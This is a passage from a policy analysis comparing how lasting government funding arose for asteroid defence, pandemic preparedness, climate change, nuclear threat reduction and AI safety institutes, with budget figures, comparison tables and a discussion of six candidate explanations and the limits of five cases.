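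By 2011 Congress had taken $1.461 billion, about a quarter of the total, back out of the account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. A later report from the same service, *The Project BioShield Act*, puts the amount committed since 2004 at about $3.3 billion, for protection against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. Smallpox is the only one of the five that spreads easily between people.

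BioShield continued after the advance fund ran out. A 2019 law authorised $7.1 billion over ten years but did not provide the money, according to ASPR, the part of the US health department that runs the programme. The 2005 asteroid search was also authorised without funding. Since 2019, Congress has funded BioShield one year at a time. The $850 million it gave for 2026 is more than the average of $710 million a year that the 2019 law authorised.

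Influenza also got its own funding because of a scare. In November 2005, after a bird flu in Asia had killed about half the people known to have caught it, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Congress provided most of it within a year, as emergency spending. The federal budget still has a line for pandemic influenza, at $308.0 million in both 2025 and 2026.

No other disease has a line like this in the agency's budget. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in December 2014, again as a one-off. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, says that money for medicines against newly emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills after Ebola, Zika and Covid. GHTC has an interest in making this claim because it wants a permanent fund, but the budget tables confirm the claim.

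#### After Covid

Even after Covid, Congress left most of the White House's plan to prepare for the next pandemic unfunded. The plan, proposed in September 2021, called for about $65 billion over seven to ten years. Health agencies later asked for a large increase, and in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said that responsibility was spread over too many agencies with competing interests. Asteroid work, by contrast, was the responsibility of a single agency, NASA.

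In a March 2024 spending package, Congress took back $4.3 billion of emergency Covid money that Republicans called unnecessary (Axios, 2024). The package also raised the regular budget of the national stockpile of emergency medicines by $15 million.

The Trump administration has cut more deeply. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first Covid vaccines used the same technology. But Congress raised the main preparedness budget lines slightly for 2026. For 2027 the White House wants $3.3 billion for all of ASPR, a cut of about $355 million, according to the agency's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The request would end grants that help hospitals prepare for disasters ($240 million) and a reserve of more than 260,000 medical volunteers.

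BARDA, the office that pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies, would lose $395.6 million, but about $105 million of that is salaries moving to another budget line. A line called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense would rise from $10 million to $327 million. The agency says its increases are mainly for making medicines and their ingredients in America, which could help in a pandemic but is also industrial policy.

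The stockpile also has to keep replacing medicines as they expire, and officials expect to add up to thirteen new products by 2029. ASPR (2026) says the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with the cost.

### Climate change: the largest sum and the quickest reversal

In June 1988, during a hot summer and a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Two years later the first President Bush signed the Global Change Research Act, which gave American climate research a legal basis and required federal agencies to coordinate their research and report to Congress regularly. More than a dozen agencies each pay for their own share of the programme, which has never had a single budget. NASA's satellites have long been the most expensive part.

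Presidents of both parties kept this arrangement going for 35 years, and it helped that no single vote in Congress could end it. The Trump administration ended it without a vote in April 2025 by cancelling the contract for the staff who coordinated the programme and dismissing the scientists writing its next report.

Large-scale funding to cut emissions, rather than to study climate change, came with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. Its sponsors put its energy and climate measures at $369 billion over ten years. No single disaster prompted the act. Democrats, who controlled both houses of Congress by tiny margins, passed it without any Republican votes.

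Most of that money came as tax credits, which lower the tax bills of companies that build wind farms, for example, or people who buy electric cars. Supporters hoped the law would be hard to undo because tax credits don't need a yearly vote and new factories were going up in many Republican districts. But in July 2025 Republicans passed a law, with no Democratic votes, that ended the credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for the wind and solar credits. It kept many credits for nuclear power, batteries and geothermal energy, which suggests that measures last longer when supporters can defend them without mentioning the climate.

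The same law gave the agency that makes America's nuclear warheads an extra $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### Nuclear war: paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

At a White House forum in the 1990s, Sam Nunn explained how he came to worry more about nuclear accident and theft than about a deliberate Soviet attack. In 1975, as a Democratic senator from Georgia, he was touring American nuclear bases in Germany when a guard handed him a note asking him to come to the barracks that evening. There he heard that men guarding the weapons were on drugs. He later asked a general whether either superpower could tell where a single missile had come from. After six months' work, the general's staff rated America's ability fair and the Soviet Union's much worse. Nunn found that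 alarming, since the Soviets might blame the United States for somebody else's missile.

In August 1991 some Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn met Gorbachev days after the coup failed and noticed that he became uneasy when asked who had controlled the nuclear weapons. With Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, Nunn tried to add $1 billion to a $291 billion defence bill to feed the Soviets and help them dismantle weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, they had to drop the proposal because members of both parties wanted to spend the money at home and President Bush would not back it. Polls also showed that Americans opposed direct aid.

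Then Ash Carter of Harvard finished a study of how secure the Soviet weapons were. Nunn recruited Richard Lugar, an influential Republican, and they had Carter brief other senators. The Senate passed their new amendment by 86 votes to 8. Nunn remembered the reversal as taking six or eight weeks, but the retreat and the vote were both in November 1991, less than a month apart.

The reversal is unusually informative because the Soviet Union was just as dangerous, and the American economy just as weak, before and after it. But senators had since heard expert evidence, a Republican was sponsoring the plan, and the request had shrunk to $400 million for weapons alone. Nunn credits the expert study and Lugar's sponsorship, but the smaller sum and narrower purpose could have mattered as much.

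#### A slow start and a long life

The money was slow to reach the former Soviet Union. Nunn explained that the White House had not thought of the programme and Congress had not provided new funds. The Pentagon had to take the $400 million from its other programmes, which gave it a reason to delay. American officials also had to negotiate a legal agreement with each country before spending money there.

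Congress still kept the programme going, with $300–400 million a year from 1992 to 1998 and more than $400 million a year after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). In 1997 the Energy and State Departments began to run and budget for their own parts of the work. Combined funding across Defense, Energy and State later passed $1 billion a year and totalled more than $13 billion by 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

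Opponents kept calling the program foreign aid and argued that Russia could spend whatever it saved on new weapons. Supporters answered that the United States was protecting itself, and when one justification weakened, they offered another. In 1991 they warned of chaos in the Soviet Union. By the mid-1990s they were talking about smugglers and terrorists, and after the attacks of September 2001 nearly everyone who followed the subject was talking about them too.

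Since then, funding for the Pentagon's part has fallen from $508.2 million in 2012 to $282.8 million in 2026. The Department of War requested $221.3 million for 2027 in its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. Some of this drop was to be expected, because much of the dismantling was finished and Russia let its original agreement lapse in 2013.

The Energy Department's budget for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and countering nuclear terrorism is now much larger, at $2.37 billion in 2026. The White House wants to raise it by 1% for 2027 and divide the money differently. Funding to secure nuclear material around the world would fall 26%, partly because the agency still has extra money from 2026 to spend, while funding to prepare for a nuclear attack or accident would rise 29%.

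Making and maintaining the warheads cost $20.38 billion in 2026, nearly nine times as much, even without the extra $3.9 billion. The Pentagon pays separately for the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. Larger arsenals would make a war worse if deterrence failed, so adding the two kinds of spending together would combine money for precautions with money that adds to the danger. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons prevent war would still count all the weapons spending as spending against the threat.

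#### The shrinking of private grants

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation set up by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, paid for Carter's study, and $400 million of public money followed within weeks. Other foundations were already leaving the field. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes figures from a former vice president of the MacArthur Foundation, who counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. He also said that many analysts doubted whether private money had done much to end the Cold War, but Nunn's account suggests it helped a good deal with the aftermath.

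MacArthur stayed for another quarter of a century. It gave about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors spent on nuclear issues each year, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Its goal was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. In 2021 its board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to this goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, and chose to leave after a final round of grants worth just over $30 million. The association was not a neutral source, because MacArthur had funded it for years.

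Public fear jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine a few months after that announcement, but private funding did not rise with it. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) said that support had "dwindled" and announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Nearly 500 applicants responded to the fund's first call. The donors considered more than $68 million in proposals promising, and the fund awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carnegie, the largest remaining private funder, gave $8.2 million in January 2026, including some of the fund's grants (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

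### AI: a small institute and a sudden top-up

Private donors paid for work on AI safety before governments did. In 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by a co-founder of Facebook, soon became the largest donor.

Governments followed in 2023, after ChatGPT and the pause letter. That April, Britain set up a taskforce with £100 million. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned it into the AI Safety Institute as he hosted an international summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the agency that sets technical standards, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

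Britain's institute tests the most capable AI models. By 2026 it had tested more than 30 and had over 100 technical staff, according to the science ministry's annual report (DSIT). In October 2025 the ministry planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In the same plan, the ministry allocated £327 million for 2026/27 to the Met Office, the national weather service.

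A year later, in late October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. The government did not say how many years the money was for. It would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three years to 2029/30, or to £180 million if spent in a single year.

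The government was already thinking about the danger in 2025, so something in those twelve months explains the change. The incidents are the most likely cause, but the September warnings and growing public worry came in the same period.

Ministers also tied the money to things they already wanted. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists opportunities "in every postcode" and help for British AI firms before threats. The largest share of the roughly £600 million for security went to protection against disease, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Such credits cost a company less than their price and also bring in a customer.

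AI companies' spending on the safety of their own models is hard to total because much of it is also ordinary product development. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon protects the public, but business customers would want it anyway.

### The five threats side by side

| Threat | What triggered the money | Who runs the work | First lasting budget line | Latest annual sum | What it buys |
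|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | A near miss in 1989 for the first laws, then plans for astronauts in 2010 | NASA | Own line from fiscal 2018 | $300.0m in 2026 for the new telescope alone | Telescopes, a test of deflection |
| Pandemics | Anthrax letters in 2001, then bird flu, Ebola and Covid | US health department, with other agencies | Project BioShield, 2004 | About $3.7bn in 2026 | Medicines, a stockpile, help for hospitals |
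| Climate change | Drought and Hansen's testimony in 1988, then Democratic control of Congress in 2022 | More than a dozen agencies, and the tax system | Research programme of 1990, without a budget of its own | No single figure | Satellites and research, tax credits for clean energy |
| Nuclear war | Break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 | Pentagon, later also Energy and State | Nunn-Lugar programme, 1992 | $282.8m (Pentagon) and $2.37bn (Energy) in 2026 | Dismantling weapons, guarding material, detecting tests |
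| AI | ChatGPT and public warnings in 2023, then incidents in 2026 | UK science ministry, US standards agency | UK institute, 2023 | £60m planned for 2026/27, plus a share of £120m | Tests of new models |

The last sums in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the threats, because they cover different things and some cover more than one threat. The Pentagon's nuclear programme also pays for work against biological weapons, and Britain's AI money pays for a disease laboratory. The pandemic total includes medical teams for hurricanes and large public events.

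Even the growth of a single budget depends on what people count. The White House request for the nuclear weapons agency in 2027 is 29% above 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service, and 12% above it according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*. The two figures match if the extra $3.9 billion from the 2025 law is added to the 2026 figure. Inflation matters too. The Pentagon's $400 million for threat reduction in 1992 would be worth roughly $900 million today, so that funding has fallen by more than two-thirds in real terms.

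### Six explanations

The next table shows how well six possible explanations for lasting funding fit the moment when each threat received it. For asteroids, that moment is the growth in funding after 2010, and for climate change it is the 2022 law, which was meant to last. Each entry is a judgement, and others could reasonably disagree with several.

| | Asteroids, 2010 | Pandemics, 2004 | Climate, 2022 | Nuclear war, 1991 | AI in Britain, 2023 |
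|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High public rank | No | Unclear | Among Democrats | No, fear had fallen | No |
| Focusing event | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Influential champion | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing agency that gains | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Cheap task with a clear finish | Partly | No | No | Partly | Cheap, no finish |
| Little party conflict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at the second attempt | Yes |

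**Public rank** is the worst of these explanations for which threats got funded. Nunn-Lugar began when fear of nuclear war was well below its peak, and it shrank while that fear was rising again. Britain founded its AI institute in a year when AI came last of the five threats in YouGov's poll, and asteroids have a steady budget although few people choose them. Climate change fits only if we count just the governing party's voters. It ranked near the top for Democrats, who passed the 2022 law, and near the bottom for Republicans, who cut the law back.

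A **focusing event** came before the money for pandemics each time, and before Nunn-Lugar. But the size of the event is a poor predictor of the response. Five anthrax deaths led to a programme that has run for more than 20 years, while Covid killed over a million Americans and Congress refused most of the plan that followed. Birkland's point about having a proposal ready doesn't explain the difference, because the White House had one in 2021. By then, though, Congress had already spent trillions of dollars on Covid, and the parties were fighting over almost everything about it.

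Somebody in every case could pass for an **influential champion**, but this is weak evidence that champions bring in money, because every law has a sponsor. Nunn and Aspin chaired the two committees in charge of the defence budget, and their joint effort still failed. A seat in Congress or government was more useful than fame. Gates's 2015 warning about pandemics reached a huge audience but produced no budget line.

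Dreier's explanation, that work gets funded when an existing agency gains from it, fits asteroids best. Nunn-Lugar is the clearest case against it, because the work went ahead even though the Pentagon had to give up other programmes to pay for the dismantling. But Nunn-Lugar also supports Dreier, since spending was slow while the Pentagon was paying for something it hadn't asked for, and the total grew after the Energy and State Departments had their own budgets. An agency's interest may therefore do more to increase funding than to start it. The climate tax credits, by contrast, had no agency whose budget depended on them when Congress turned against them.

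The search for kilometre-wide asteroids was a **cheap task with a clear finish**, and cost about $3 million a year. BioShield and the flu programme have lasted without a clear finish. Having one can be a weakness, because a funder may stop when the job is done or starts to look impossible. NASA's asteroid budget is due to fall after its telescope launches, and MacArthur left the nuclear field because it could no longer see how to meet its own deadline.

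Four of the five cases had **little party conflict**. The exception, the 2022 climate law, provided by far the largest sum that any of the threats received. Party conflict did not prevent that funding, but the law lost much of its force within three years. BioShield passed almost unanimously and survives. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI institute and a Labour one has expanded it. Pandemic money has become less secure since Covid divided the parties, though Congress kept the older budget lines.

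The cause could also run the other way, as a programme may avoid party conflict because it is too small to fight over. That is true of the asteroid search and of Britain's AI institute. Persbo and Seyle similarly suggest, though only in passing, that nuclear arms control may have become more partisan as its funding dried up. They work for an organisation that helps to pay for the new joint fund.

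### What five cases cannot prove

Five cases are too few to show which of the six conditions led to funding. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations, and five threats can show at most five of them. Several conditions also occur together, because a dramatic event attracts champions and temporarily reduces partisan conflict.

The cases also affect one another. The attacks of September 2001 made Congress more willing to fund BioShield and gave Nunn-Lugar a new purpose. One law in 2025 cut climate credits and paid for warheads. Treating the cases as independent therefore overstates the amount of evidence.

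A larger problem is that all five threats got money. If champions and dramatic events are just as common among threats that got none, they don't explain the funding, and researchers can't find that out by studying only successes. Supervolcanoes would be a useful sixth case because the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act lists them with the other five, but they have never had a champion like Nunn or an agency like NASA. Researchers could also include failed proposals for each threat, such as the Nunn-Aspin plan and the 2021 pandemic plan. Comparing a failed proposal with a successful one for the same threat, as the events of November 1991 allow, rules out more rival explanations than comparing different threats.
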